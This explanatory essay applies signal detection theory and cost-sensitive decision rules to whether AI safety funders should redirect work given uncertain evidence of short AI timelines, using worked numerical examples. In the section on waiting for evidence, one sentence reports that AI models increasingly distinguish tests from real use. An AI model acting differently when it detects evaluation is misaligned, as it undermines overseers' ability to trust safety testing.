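# Signal detection theory and evidence thresholds for acting on AI timelines

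## The decision and the two ways to get it wrong

Signal detection theory is a mathematical theory of how to choose between two actions when the evidence is noisy and the two possible mistakes do different amounts of harm. Radiologists reading mammograms and airport staff screening luggage make such choices. An AI safety organisation makes one when it decides whether evidence that AI may advance faster than it had planned for is strong enough to justify changing its strategy.

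The choice depends on the AI timeline, meaning the time until AI reaches a stated milestone, such as fully automated AI research. Some safety work is slow to produce results. A programme that draws students into the field, for example, may take years to produce working researchers. Other work, such as advising a company about a model it is close to releasing, produces results within months. The slow work may come too late if the timeline is short, but an organisation that gives it up for quick work loses something valuable if the timeline is long. A pivot is a change of strategy from slow work to quick work that requires a substantial sacrifice.

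Organisations face this choice now. The head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking at Coefficient Giving reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that their own timelines have shortened. The funder committed $351 million to AI safety work in 2025 and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. One of its teams plans for transformative AI arriving within a few years, while the others hedge across timelines. Jurkovic (2026) goes much further in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, arguing that most nontechnical people in AI safety should switch to work that could slow or pause AI development within 6 to 12 months. Forecasts can also move quickly. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for automated software engineering moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

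Signal detection theory began with radar. According to Acoustics Today (2021), the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan developed it in the 1950s. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox worked out in *The theory of signal detectability* (1954) how an observer watching a varying voltage should decide whether its source is noise alone or a signal plus noise. Tanner and Swets applied the approach to people trying to see faint lights in *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (1954), and psychologists and doctors have used it ever since.

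### A funder with one decision to make

A hypothetical funder spends its whole budget on research that pays off slowly. It can pivot, moving that budget to work that pays off within two years, or leave it where it is. In a short-timeline world, fully automated AI research arrives within three years; in a long-timeline world, it arrives later or never. Before looking at new evidence, the funder puts the probability of a short-timeline world at 20%, which is the base rate. The funder loses 1 unit if it pivots in a long-timeline world and 5 units if it fails to pivot in a short-timeline world. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Whether a real funder could estimate its own losses is a harder question.

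Two actions in two possible worlds give four outcomes. The table is the funder's payoff matrix, with invented values for the outcomes, all in the same units.

| | Pivot | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| Short-timeline world | Hit: 6 | Miss: 1 |
| Long-timeline world | False alarm: 9 | Correct rejection: 10 |

In a hit, the funder moves its money and the quick projects finish before the milestone arrives. It loses the slow research, but most of that would have come too late anyway. In a miss, the funder keeps paying for slow research and the milestone arrives while the work is half done, so little of it is useful. In a false alarm, the funder shuts down good long-term programmes that would have had time to produce results, and their staff leave. The quick projects still do some good, but less than the work they replaced. In a correct rejection, the funder looks at the evidence and keeps funding the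 slow research, which matures in time.

The cost of an error is the difference between the two entries in the same row. In the short-timeline row, a hit gives the funder 6 and a miss gives it 1, so the miss cost is 5. In the long-timeline row, a correct rejection gives it 10 and a false alarm gives it 9, so the false-alarm cost is 1. Comparing a miss with the best outcome in the whole table would overstate its cost as 9, because 4 of those units come from being in a short-timeline world, which the funder's decision can't change. A false alarm likewise costs less than the funder's whole budget, because money that goes early to work worth doing even on long timelines is only partly wasted. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grantmaking thinks most of the organization's AI work is of this kind.

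The cost of an error is measured against the correct decision, so any cost of deciding correctly matters too. Pivoting can be disruptive even when it succeeds. Coefficient Giving staff write in *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that, as their timelines shortened, they moved staff time towards filling gaps for which they had received few good applications, and had to close an open call for grant proposals to do it. Suppose the values in the table leave out a disruption like this because it would cost the funder 1 unit in either world. Including it lowers the value of the hit to 5 and the false alarm to 8. The miss cost then falls from 5 to 4 and the false-alarm cost doubles from 1 to 2, so the cost ratio, the miss cost divided by the false-alarm cost, drops from 5 to 2.

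A payoff matrix can also change without any change in beliefs about timelines. Kairos, an organisation founded in 2024 to bring talented people into AI safety, once worried that its work with people early in their careers would take too long to have an impact if timelines were short. It estimated that its most promising participants needed one to three years, and it considered a major redirection. It now estimates five to nine months and has chosen to expand its support for university groups. This raises the value of the "miss" cell in the funder's table, because continuing this work in a short-timeline world does less damage if the work has an impact sooner. Kairos's estimate covers only the people it judges most promising, so the gain for its programmes as a whole may be smaller.

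### Two curves and a cut-off

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* describes someone looking down a street on a foggy night. The observer combines footsteps, a trace of perfume and a vague outline into a single number, the strength of the evidence that a person is approaching. The number is higher on average when someone is there. It also varies with the thickness of the fog and the noise in the observer's senses, so it is sometimes high when the street is empty and low when someone is there.

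Evidence about AI timelines varies in a similar way. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grantmaking cites rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of coding agents, revenue growth at AI companies and daily experience of using AI. If the funder combined all such evidence into one score, that score could have come out differently even with the same true timeline. For example, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, one of the leading developers. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks were analysed, and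 fell to 1.4 times when other companies' models were included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. A funder that used any one of these figures as its score would be using one value from a wide range of possible ones.

Now picture every score the funder might see in a long-timeline world as a bell curve along a line, and every score it might see in a short-timeline world as another bell curve further to the right. In the standard version of the theory both curves have the same width, and they overlap. Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between their peaks in units of that width:

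d′ = (average score in the short-timeline world − average score in the long-timeline world) / standard deviation of the noise

If d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the score is useless, but if d′ is 4, they barely overlap and the funder would seldom make the wrong decision.

For scores in between, the funder needs a cut-off, called the criterion, above which it pivots. The hit rate is the probability of pivoting in a short-timeline world, which equals the share of the short-timeline curve to the right of the criterion. The false-alarm rate is the same share of the long-timeline curve. In medical testing, the hit rate is called sensitivity, and specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate. The table below measures scores in standard deviations from the average score in the long-timeline world.

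| Criterion | False-alarm rate | Hit rate if d′ = 1 | Hit rate if d′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 69% | 93% |
| 1 | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 31% | 69% |
| 2 | 2% | 16% | 50% |

Reading down a column shows that the funder cannot raise the criterion to reduce false alarms without also reducing hits. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the criterion moves gives the ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve. Each value of d′ has its own curve. When the evidence is worthless (d′ = 0), the curve is a diagonal line along which the two rates are equal. As d′ rises, the curve bows towards the top left corner, where the funder pivots in every short-timeline world and in no long-timeline world.

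Landy shows that the area under the curve is the probability that a score drawn at random from the short-timeline world is higher than one drawn at random from the other world. The area is 76% for a d′ of 1 and 92% for a d′ of 2.

The base rate also affects how often a pivot is right. Suppose the funder faces its decision 100 times, with a d′ of 1 and a criterion of 0.5. Timelines are short in 20 of these cases, and the funder pivots in about 14 of them and misses 6. Timelines are long in the other 80, and it pivots in about 25 of them and stays put in 55. It therefore pivots 39 times and is right in only 14 of them, or 36%, although its hit rate is 69%. The hit rate is the chance of a pivot given a short timeline, whereas the 36% is the chance of a short timeline given a pivot, which can be far smaller than the hit rate when the base rate is low.

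A funder that is wrong in most of its pivots can still lose less than one that never pivots. The first funder's 6 misses and 25 false alarms lose it about 55 units. The funder that never pivots is right more often, 80 times out of 100 against 69, but loses 100 units because all 20 of its errors are misses. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, make the same point with a simulated task in which a correct answer earned 10 points, a false alarm lost 15 and a miss lost 1. The most accurate criterion gave 84% correct answers and an average of 7.1 points, while a more cautious one gave 82% and 7.5 points. How often an organisation turned out to be right about timelines is therefore a poor measure of its decisions.

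### Good evidence and readiness to act

The discriminability of the evidence and the placement of the criterion are easy to confuse, because both affect how often an organisation recognises a short-timeline world. In the table of rates, a funder with weak evidence (a d′ of 1) and a criterion of 0.5 has a hit rate of 69%, and so does a funder with much better evidence (a d′ of 2) and a criterion of 1.5. Their false-alarm rates differ, at 31% and 7%. Someone who announces every year that AI is about to transform the world will have a perfect hit rate when it does, but this doesn't show any skill at telling short-timeline worlds from long ones.

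Organisations can disagree about whether to act for different reasons. Jurkovic calls METR's findings at Anthropic "substantial evidence" that superintelligence is less than two years away, and wants people to change their work at once. Another reader might agree about the strength of that evidence but not change their work, because they would lose more by abandoning a long programme or because they started from a lower base rate. Or the reader might have the same base rate and as little to lose as Jurkovic, but think that METR's figures would look much the same if timelines were long. Better measurements could settle the disagreement about the figures, but not the one about how much each would lose by changing course.

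In a laboratory, experimenters can separate discriminability from readiness to act by counting hits and false alarms. They convert the two rates into z-scores, which are positions on a standard bell curve, and subtract the false-alarm z-score from the hit z-score to get d′, the measure of discriminability. In Landy's worked example, an observer has 47 hits in 60 trials with a signal (78%) and 21 false alarms in 60 trials without one (35%), which gives a d′ of about 1.17. The calculation requires many trials of both kinds, with the true answer known for each. A funder deciding whether to pivot has one trial and does not yet know the answer, so it has to estimate d′ from something other than its own record.

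The division into two worlds is also a simplification. If automated AI research arrives a month after the three-year limit, the funder is in a long-timeline world, although its position is almost the same as if the research had arrived a month before the limit. A real funder can also move part of its budget, as Coefficient Giving does when one team plans for short timelines and the rest hedge. The all-or-nothing version is useful because it gives each error a single definite loss, and the funder can use these losses and the base rate to calculate where to set its criterion.

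## Where the threshold should sit when errors cost different amounts

Suppose the funder has its score. Let p be the probability of a short-timeline world once the funder has taken the score into account. If it pivots, it loses something only in a long-timeline world, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × the false-alarm cost. If it stays, it loses something only in a short-timeline world, so its expected loss is p × the miss cost. It should pivot when staying has the larger expected loss:

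p × miss cost > (1 − p) × false-alarm cost

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) and by the miss cost gives:

p / (1 − p) > false-alarm cost / miss cost

The left side is the odds of a short-timeline world after the evidence. A probability of 20%, for example, is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is in a short-timeline world than in a long-timeline one. For a score, the likelihood ratio is the height of the short-timeline curve at that score divided by the height of the long-timeline curve. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with glaucoma, a disease that raises the pressure inside the eye. The curve for diseased eyes is about twice as high as the curve for normal eyes at a pressure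 of 30 and half as high at a pressure of 20, so the likelihood ratios are about 2 and 1/2.

Putting Bayes' rule into the inequality and moving the base rate to the right gives the rule for the evidence. Pivot when:

likelihood ratio > (odds against a short-timeline world) × (false-alarm cost / miss cost)

The right side is the critical likelihood ratio, written β. The funder's base rate of 20% means odds of 4 to 1 against a short-timeline world, and its costs are 1 for a false alarm and 5 for a miss, so β is 4 × 1/5 = 0.8. A low base rate raises β and a high miss cost lowers it, and for the funder these effects almost cancel, leaving β close to 1. Landy points out that airport screeners face the same two effects, because bombs are very rare and missing one is a disaster.

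To get from β to a criterion, the funder needs the shape of the curves. If both have a standard deviation of 1, with averages of 0 and d′, the ratio of their heights at a score x is:

likelihood ratio = exp(d′x − d′²/2)

Setting this equal to β and taking logarithms gives the best criterion, x*:

x* = ln(β)/d′ + d′/2

The second term is the midpoint between the two averages, where the curves cross and the evidence favours neither world. The first term moves the criterion to the right of the midpoint if β is above 1 and to the left if β is below 1. The funder has a β of 0.8 and a d′ of 1, so the first term is ln(0.8), or −0.22, and the criterion is 0.28. The criterion of 0.5 in the earlier example was slightly too strict. Over 100 decisions, the funder would lose 55.5 units using 0.5 and 54.8 using 0.28.

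A funder that decides only once will never experience the average outcome, but it can still use the rule of minimising expected loss if losses are measured by how much it cares about each outcome, including any special dread of disaster. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, notes that replacing expected cost with expected utility complicates the cost term in the rule but leaves the rest of its structure unchanged.

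### The same rule as a probability

Computer scientists arrived at this rule from another direction. Cost-sensitive classification is the part of machine learning that deals with sorting cases into categories when some mistakes are worse than others. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, worked out how probable a category must be before a program should act as if a case belongs to it. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, give the formula in its simplest form, which for the funder is:

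action probability = false-alarm cost / (false-alarm cost + miss cost)

With costs of 1 and 5, the action probability is 1/6, or 16.7%. The formula rearranges the first inequality in this section, so it always gives the same decision as the likelihood-ratio threshold of 0.8. For example, a score of 1 has a likelihood ratio of 1.65 and raises the probability of a short-timeline world from 20% to 29%. Both values are above their thresholds, and pivoting has the lower expected loss, at 0.71 compared with 1.46 for staying. A score of 0 has a likelihood ratio of 0.61 and lowers the probability to 13%, so both rules favour staying. At a score of 0.28, the probability is 16.7% and the two actions have the same expected loss.

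The action probability does not depend on the base rate. The base rate affects p, so a funder that starts from a lower base rate needs stronger evidence to reach 16.7%. With the same costs and a d′ of 1, the best criterion is −1.11 for a base rate of 50%, 0.28 for 20% and 1.84 for 5%. An organisation therefore does not need to agree on a base rate to decide how probable short timelines must be before it acts, but it does need to agree on one to decide how strong the evidence must be. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) draw the same conclusion for scientists who want to demand more evidence when a mistake would do more harm.

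Two organisations can therefore act on the same evidence but have different action probabilities. Suppose a second funder has a base rate of 5.9% (odds of 16 to 1 against) and a cost ratio of 20. Its β is 16/20, or 0.8, the same as the first funder's, but its action probability is 4.8%. Ling and Sheng describe base rates and costs as interchangeable for this reason. Strictly, the odds are interchangeable with costs, since doubling the odds of a short-timeline world moves the criterion as far as doubling the miss cost.

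With an action probability of 16.7%, the funder can pivot even when it thinks long timelines are five times as likely as short ones. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment although it is probably legitimate. The bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. It loses the whole amount by approving a fraudulent payment and earns 2% of the amount by approving a legitimate one. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 40%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. An organisation may likewise need different action probabilities for different programmes. A probability high enough to justify redirecting a programme that is easy to restart might be too low to justify closing one that took ten years to build.

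The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer how someone weighs the two errors from the probability at which they act. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same arithmetic, an organisation that will pivot only when short timelines are more likely than not is treating the two errors as equally bad. One that waits for 90% is treating a false alarm as nine times as bad as a miss. If it would reject a ratio that high when asked directly, it should lower the probability at which it acts.

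An action probability is useful only if the funder compares it with a probability that reflects its own base rate. Suppose evidence moved a forecaster from 50% to 80%. Their odds rose from 1 to 4, which implies a likelihood ratio of 4. The same evidence should move the funder from 20% to 50%, and an organisation starting from 5% to only 17%. Elkan proves a general formula for this conversion, which requires that the parties agree on how probable the evidence is in each world and differ only about how probable the worlds are.

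The funder may also have more than two options. Swets and colleagues suggest using several thresholds when there are several degrees of action. Suppose the funder could move half its budget to quick work, losing 1.5 units in a short-timeline world and 0.2 in a long-timeline one, compared with the best choice in each. It should then move nothing if the probability of a short-timeline world is below 5%, half its budget between 5% and 35%, and all of it above 35%. The numbers are invented, and they reflect an assumption that the first half of the money does more good in quick work than the second half. If each half did the same amount of good, the funder would have no reason to split its budget, and the single threshold of 16.7% would apply again.

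### How the cost ratio moves the criterion

The next table applies the rule to different cost ratios, with the base rate at 20% and d′ at 1.

| Cost ratio | Action probability | Critical likelihood ratio (β) | Criterion | False-alarm rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 1.89 | 3% | 19% |
| 2 | 33% | 2 | 1.19 | 12% | 42% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 0.8 | 0.28 | 39% | 77% |
| 10 | 9% | 0.4 | −0.42 | 66% | 92% |

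If the two errors are equally bad, the funder should pivot only on very strong evidence, and it will miss four out of five short-timeline worlds. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the funder should act on weaker evidence, and it will pivot by mistake in two out of three long-timeline worlds.

At a cost ratio of 5, the action probability of 16.7% is below the base rate of 20%. The funder should therefore pivot before seeing any new evidence, and only evidence against short timelines should stop it. The default changes at a cost ratio of 4, which equals the odds against a short-timeline world. Below 4, the funder should not pivot unless the evidence favours short timelines.

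A modest change in the estimated costs can move the funder across that line. In the earlier example, adding a disruption cost of 1 unit to any pivot reduced the cost ratio from 5 to 2. The action probability then doubles to 33%, and the funder needs evidence at least twice as probable in a short-timeline world as in a long-timeline one. An organisation that leaves out the cost of closing programmes and retraining staff may wrongly believe that it should pivot by default.

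Elkan warns that people often measure different costs from different starting points. His example is a cost matrix published with a German dataset on loan applicants, in which refusing a good customer costs 1, lending to a bad one costs 5, and either correct decision costs 0. Elkan objects that the two entries for refusal should be equal, because a refusal leaves the bank with the same cash whether or not the customer would have repaid. He compares a bank that has one customer for each of the four entries with a bank that lends to four people who all repay. The second bank ends up 8 units better off, but the matrix gives a difference of only 6.

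The funder's costs have the same form as that matrix, with a 1, a 5 and two zeros. Elkan's objection applies if the funder wants to add up its gains and losses, but not if it only wants to choose an action. Ling and Sheng show that subtracting the same amount from both entries for one true state does not change the best decision. The bank should refuse a loan when the probability of default is above 1/6, whether it uses the published matrix or Elkan's cash accounts.

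Counting the same value twice changes the decision. The funder might record a miss as −5, because it fails to do valuable work, and a hit as +5, because it does that work. The gap between them would then be 10, and the action probability would fall from 16.7% to 9%. The funder can avoid this mistake by taking the difference between the two actions within each world, as the payoff matrix in the previous section does. If this difference showed that quick work was worth as much as slow research even in a long-timeline world, the false-alarm cost would be zero and the funder should pivot whatever its score.

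A funder that is unsure of the cost of an error should set its criterion using the average cost. If the miss cost is equally likely to be 1 or 9, the average is 5 and the best criterion is 0.28. Averaging the best criteria for the two costs, 1.89 and −0.31, would give 0.79 and make the funder too slow to pivot. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, found the same kind of asymmetry in a model of a commuter who looks at the sky and chooses between cycling and driving. Raising the cost of one error by 40 points moved the commuter's best criterion by a different amount than lowering it by 40 points did.

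### Weak evidence and fixed policies

The quality of the evidence also affects where the criterion should sit. This table keeps the cost ratio at 5 and the base rate at 20%.

| d′ | Criterion | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Loss over 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always pivot | 100% | 100% | 80.0 |
| 0.25 | −0.77 | 78% | 85% | 77.7 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 39% | 77% | 54.8 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 19% | 87% | 28.3 |

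If the evidence is worthless, the funder should always pivot, because always pivoting loses 80 units over 100 decisions and never pivoting loses 100. With a d′ of 0.25, it should still pivot about four times in five, and using the evidence reduces its loss by only 2.3 units. Scores from such weak evidence seldom have a likelihood ratio far from 1, so they seldom change which choice is better given the base rate and the losses from each error.

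With a lower cost ratio, the funder should almost never act on the same weak evidence. If the cost ratio is 2 and d′ is 0.25, the best criterion is 2.90, and the funder would pivot in about one in 250 short-timeline worlds. Two organisations with the same weak evidence and the same base rate could therefore follow nearly opposite policies, without either making a mistake, if their cost ratios were 5 and 2. Kaivanto bases his red, amber and green zones for AI regulation on this tendency of weak evidence to produce fixed policies.

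The hit rate in the table falls from 85% to 77% as d′ rises from 0.25 to 1. At first, better evidence lets the funder pivot less indiscriminately, which prevents many false alarms but causes a few more misses. The total loss falls at every step, so an organisation that judged itself by hit rate alone would wrongly conclude that better evidence had harmed it.

Better evidence also brings the best criterion closer to the midpoint between the curves. In the table, the gap shrinks from 0.89 standard deviations to 0.22 and then 0.11. Comparing two organisations' criteria can therefore mislead if their evidence differs in quality. *Failure to Affect Decision Criteria During Recognition Memory* had to adjust each person's criterion statistically for this effect when it tested whether magnetic stimulation of the brain could change how readily people reported recognising something.

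Medical researchers judge a new test by how much it improves on the better of two fixed policies, always acting or never acting. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*, for instance, compares two fixed policies, sending all heart patients straight to an invasive scan or sending none, with using a model to choose which ones to send. By that standard, evidence with a d′ of 1 is worth 25 units to the funder over 100 decisions, or 0.25 units per decision.

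### The best point on the ROC curve

The ROC curve shows the same rule. If the funder lowers its criterion slightly, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate both rise, each in proportion to the height of its own bell curve at the criterion. The slope of the ROC curve is therefore the likelihood ratio at the criterion. The curve flattens from the lower left, where the funder pivots only on strong evidence, to the upper right, where it pivots on almost any evidence.

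In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett add straight lines that join points with the same expected cost. On the funder's graph, the slope of these lines is β, the odds against a short-timeline world multiplied by the false-alarm cost and divided by the miss cost. Lines nearer the top left have a lower expected cost, so the funder's best option is on the line nearest that corner that still touches its ROC curve. That line is tangent to the curve at one point, where both have a slope of 0.8.

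The table follows the curve for a d′ of 1, from strict criteria to lenient ones.

| Criterion | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Slope of the ROC curve | Loss over 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 2.72 | 74.5 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 50.0% | 1.65 | 62.7 |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 69.1% | 1.00 | 55.5 |
| 0.28 | 39.1% | 76.5% | 0.80 | 54.8 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 84.1% | 0.61 | 55.9 |
| −0.5 | 69.1% | 93.3% | 0.37 | 62.0 |

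Lowering the criterion from 0.5 to 0.28 raises the hit rate by 7.4 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 8.2. Of every 100 decisions, 20 are made in short-timeline worlds, where each miss adds 5 units of loss, so the extra hits prevent 7.4 units. The other 80 are made in long-timeline worlds, where each false alarm adds 1 unit, so the extra false alarms add 6.6 units. Lowering the criterion further, from 0.28 to 0, prevents another 7.6 units but adds 8.7. Total loss changes little near the best criterion, 0.28, so a small error in the assumed ratio of losses does little harm.

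Swets and colleagues give a medical example of moving along a curve. A radiologist who acts when the probability of breast cancer is above 5% might catch 80% of cancers and raise the alarm for 20% of healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% might change those rates to 95% and 50%. d′ is 1.68 at the first threshold and 1.64 at the second, so the radiologist is almost as good at telling the groups apart as before and has mainly become more willing to act. By the formula for the action probability, the change would make sense if the radiologist now thought a missed cancer was 49 times as bad as a false alarm, rather than 19 times.

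Swets and colleagues report that, in practice, the slope at people's thresholds ranges from about 5 for a strict threshold to 1/5 for a lenient one. The funder's slopes, from 4 at a cost ratio of 1 to 0.4 at a cost ratio of 10, fall inside that range. Someone who thought a miss a thousand times as costly as a false alarm would have a slope of 0.004 and a criterion of about −5. With a d′ of 1, hardly any score would fall below that criterion, so evidence of this quality would be useless to them. Only an argument about the costs or the base rate could persuade them not to act.

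### When one cut-off is not enough

The formula for the criterion assumes that scores vary equally in both worlds, but they may not. In some short-timeline worlds AI companies might publish striking results, while in others they might keep their best systems secret, so public evidence would sometimes be very strong and sometimes very weak. Suppose the short-timeline curve is twice as wide as the long-timeline one, with the averages still 1 apart on the funder's scale. The likelihood ratio is then above 0.8, and the funder should pivot, when the score is above 0.97 and also when it is below −1.64.

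A very low score favours a short-timeline world here because that world's curve is wider, and Landy shows that the wider of two bell curves is always higher at both extremes. Over 100 decisions, the funder loses 57.4 units by using both cut-offs, 62.7 by using only the upper one, and 67.2 by keeping the old criterion of 0.28.

Whether the funder should act on the lower cut-off depends on why the curves differ. If secrecy accompanies rapid progress, unusually weak public evidence might be a warning. But if the funder chose a wide bell curve only because it was unsure what a short-timeline world would look like, the lower cut-off may just reflect the curve's shape in a region where the funder has no data. It would then be absurd to pivot because AI progress looked exceptionally slow.

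Unequal widths also distort the ROC curve. Kaivanto notes that with bell curves, its slope falls steadily from left to right only if the widths are equal. In this example, a single criterion below −1 would produce a false-alarm rate higher than the hit rate, which is worse than deciding at random. The tangent rule then needs an extra check, because a line can touch the curve at a point that is not the best one. For this check, Provost and Fawcett stretch a boundary around the top left of all the available points, like a string pulled tight, and discard any point below it, since no combination of costs and base rates could make that point the best choice.

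The likelihood ratio rule still applies, because its derivation does not assume bell curves. It works for any two distributions, including counts of events, provided the funder knows how probable its evidence is in each world. Those probabilities are harder to work out when the evidence is not a single score. The funder has to find a way to combine benchmark results, company revenues, expert forecasts and the actions of its peers.

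If the sources are independent within each world, the funder can multiply their likelihood ratios. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives the combined d′ of two such sources as the square root of the sum of their squared d′ values, so two sources with a d′ of 1 each combine to 1.41. If one of them gives only a yes or no, as an alarm does, the combined d′ is at most about 1.3.

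Another organisation's decision to pivot is a yes-or-no source of this kind. Suppose a peer has the same costs and base rate as the funder, uses the best criterion, and has independent evidence with a d′ of 1. It will pivot 77% of the time in a short-timeline world and 39% of the time in a long-timeline one, so it is about twice as likely to pivot if timelines are short. If the peer pivots, the funder should lower its own criterion from 0.28 to −0.39. If the peer looks at its evidence and stays, the funder should raise its criterion to 1.23. Meyer and Kuchar also find that people who put too much trust in a poor alarm can do worse than they would without it, so a funder should adjust its criterion less when the peer is badly informed.

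The assumption of independence is doubtful because AI safety organisations read the same reports, and a peer's pivot may reflect evidence that the funder has already counted. If two sources with a d′ of 1 have a correlation of 0.5 within each world, their combined d′ is only 1.15. Swets and colleagues warn that counting the same information twice doubles its influence and distorts the final probability. For example, Lorica's article and Jurkovic's essay both rely on METR's assessment of Anthropic. If a funder gave each a likelihood ratio of 3 and multiplied the two, its probability of a short-timeline world would rise from 20% to 69%. If both were repeating a single measurement, it should rise only to 43%. With equal error costs and a 50% threshold for acting, the funder would then pivot by mistake.

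A naive Bayesian classifier, a program that treats every piece of evidence as independent, makes the same error. Elkan reports that its probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1. It still tends to rank cases in the right order, so his remedy is to keep the ranking and find by trial which of the program's exaggerated probabilities corresponds to the true action probability. The statistical rules that Swets and colleagues recommend for medicine avoid double counting by counting only what each new piece of evidence adds to the rest. Both methods need past cases with known outcomes, which the funder lacks, so it has to judge how much its sources overlap.

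## When waiting for more evidence is also a choice

So far the funder has had one score and two options. Because evidence about timelines keeps arriving, the funder can also wait. Waiting should improve its evidence, but if timelines are short, it also uses up time in which quick work could help.

Governments face a version of the same problem, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI put it more starkly in its July 2026 *Preliminary Report*, saying that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed. How long to wait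 depends on how much better the evidence would become and how much harm the delay would cause.

### The value of one more score

Suppose the funder has a score today and will get another in six months. The later score is independent of today's within each world and also has a d′ of 1, so their combined d′ is 1.41. With the best criterion, the funder's false-alarm rate falls from 39% to 29% and its hit rate rises from 77% to 81%. Its expected loss is then:

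0.8 × 0.291 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.194 × 5 = 0.43

Using today's score alone, it loses 0.55 on average. The later score therefore saves 0.12 units per decision, before counting the cost of delay.

Suppose also that the funder freezes its budget while it waits. In a long-timeline world, starting work six months late does no harm. In a short-timeline world, the funder loses some amount c, whatever it then decides. Short-timeline worlds have a probability of 20%, so the average loss from waiting is 0.2c. Always waiting is worthwhile only if 0.2c is less than 0.12, so c must be below about 0.6 units, or 12% of the miss cost.

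A six-month delay could easily lose more than that. In a short-timeline world, the milestone arrives within three years, so six months is at least a sixth of the time left. If quick work loses value in proportion to the time lost, the delay reduces its value by at least 0.83 units. A three-month delay might reduce it by only 0.42 units, and would be worthwhile if the later score were just as good.

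The limit falls sharply if the later score adds less information. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.5 within each world, perhaps because both draw on the same benchmarks, always waiting is worthwhile only if the loss from delay is below 0.23 units. If the later score is independent but has a d′ of 0.5, the limit is 0.18. Evidence also does not always improve with time. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable.

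The funder can do better by looking at today's score before deciding whether to wait. A score of 2 raises the probability of a short-timeline world to 53%. The funder would then stay only if the later score were below −1.22, which has about a 6% chance of happening. Waiting would rarely change the decision, but the funder would lose c in more than half of such cases. If today's score instead leaves the probability close to 16.7%, the later score could easily change the decision.

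The next table compares the losses from three policies over 100 decisions. The last column gives the probabilities of a short-timeline world, given today's score, at which the funder should wait.

| Cost of delay in a short-timeline world | Never wait | Always wait | Wait only after a borderline score | Borderline range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 | Any probability |
| 0.6 | 54.8 | 54.7 | 49.7 | 7% to 26% |
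| 1 | 54.8 | 62.7 | 52.3 | 9% to 22% |
| 2 | 54.8 | 82.7 | 54.8 | None |

With a delay cost of 0.6 units, always waiting gains almost nothing, but waiting only after a borderline score saves about 5 units. The funder would wait in 55 cases out of 100, because many scores are borderline when d′ is only 1. No score justifies waiting once the delay cost exceeds 1.9 units, or 38% of the miss cost.

Being able to wait also raises the probability at which the funder should pivot immediately. If it must choose between pivoting now and never pivoting, the action probability is 16.7%. If it can wait at a loss of 0.6, it should pivot immediately only when the probability is above 26%.

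### Two boundaries with a space between them

Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, worked out a general method for this kind of problem during the Second World War. Factory inspectors used to test a fixed number of items from each batch. In Wald's sequential probability ratio test, they test one item at a time and multiply the likelihood ratios as they go. They keep testing while the running product is between a lower and an upper boundary, and stop when it crosses either one.

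Applied to the funder, the upper boundary leads to a pivot and the lower one to staying. Wald's approximate formulas for them are:

upper boundary = hit rate / false-alarm rate

lower boundary = miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate)

If the funder wants a false-alarm rate and a miss rate of 10% each, the boundaries are 9 and 1/9. With independent scores that each have a d′ of 1, Wald's approximations give an average of about 3.5 scores before the test ends. A test with a fixed number of scores would need 7 for the same error rates. The sequential test saves time because it stops early when the first few scores strongly favor the same conclusion. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

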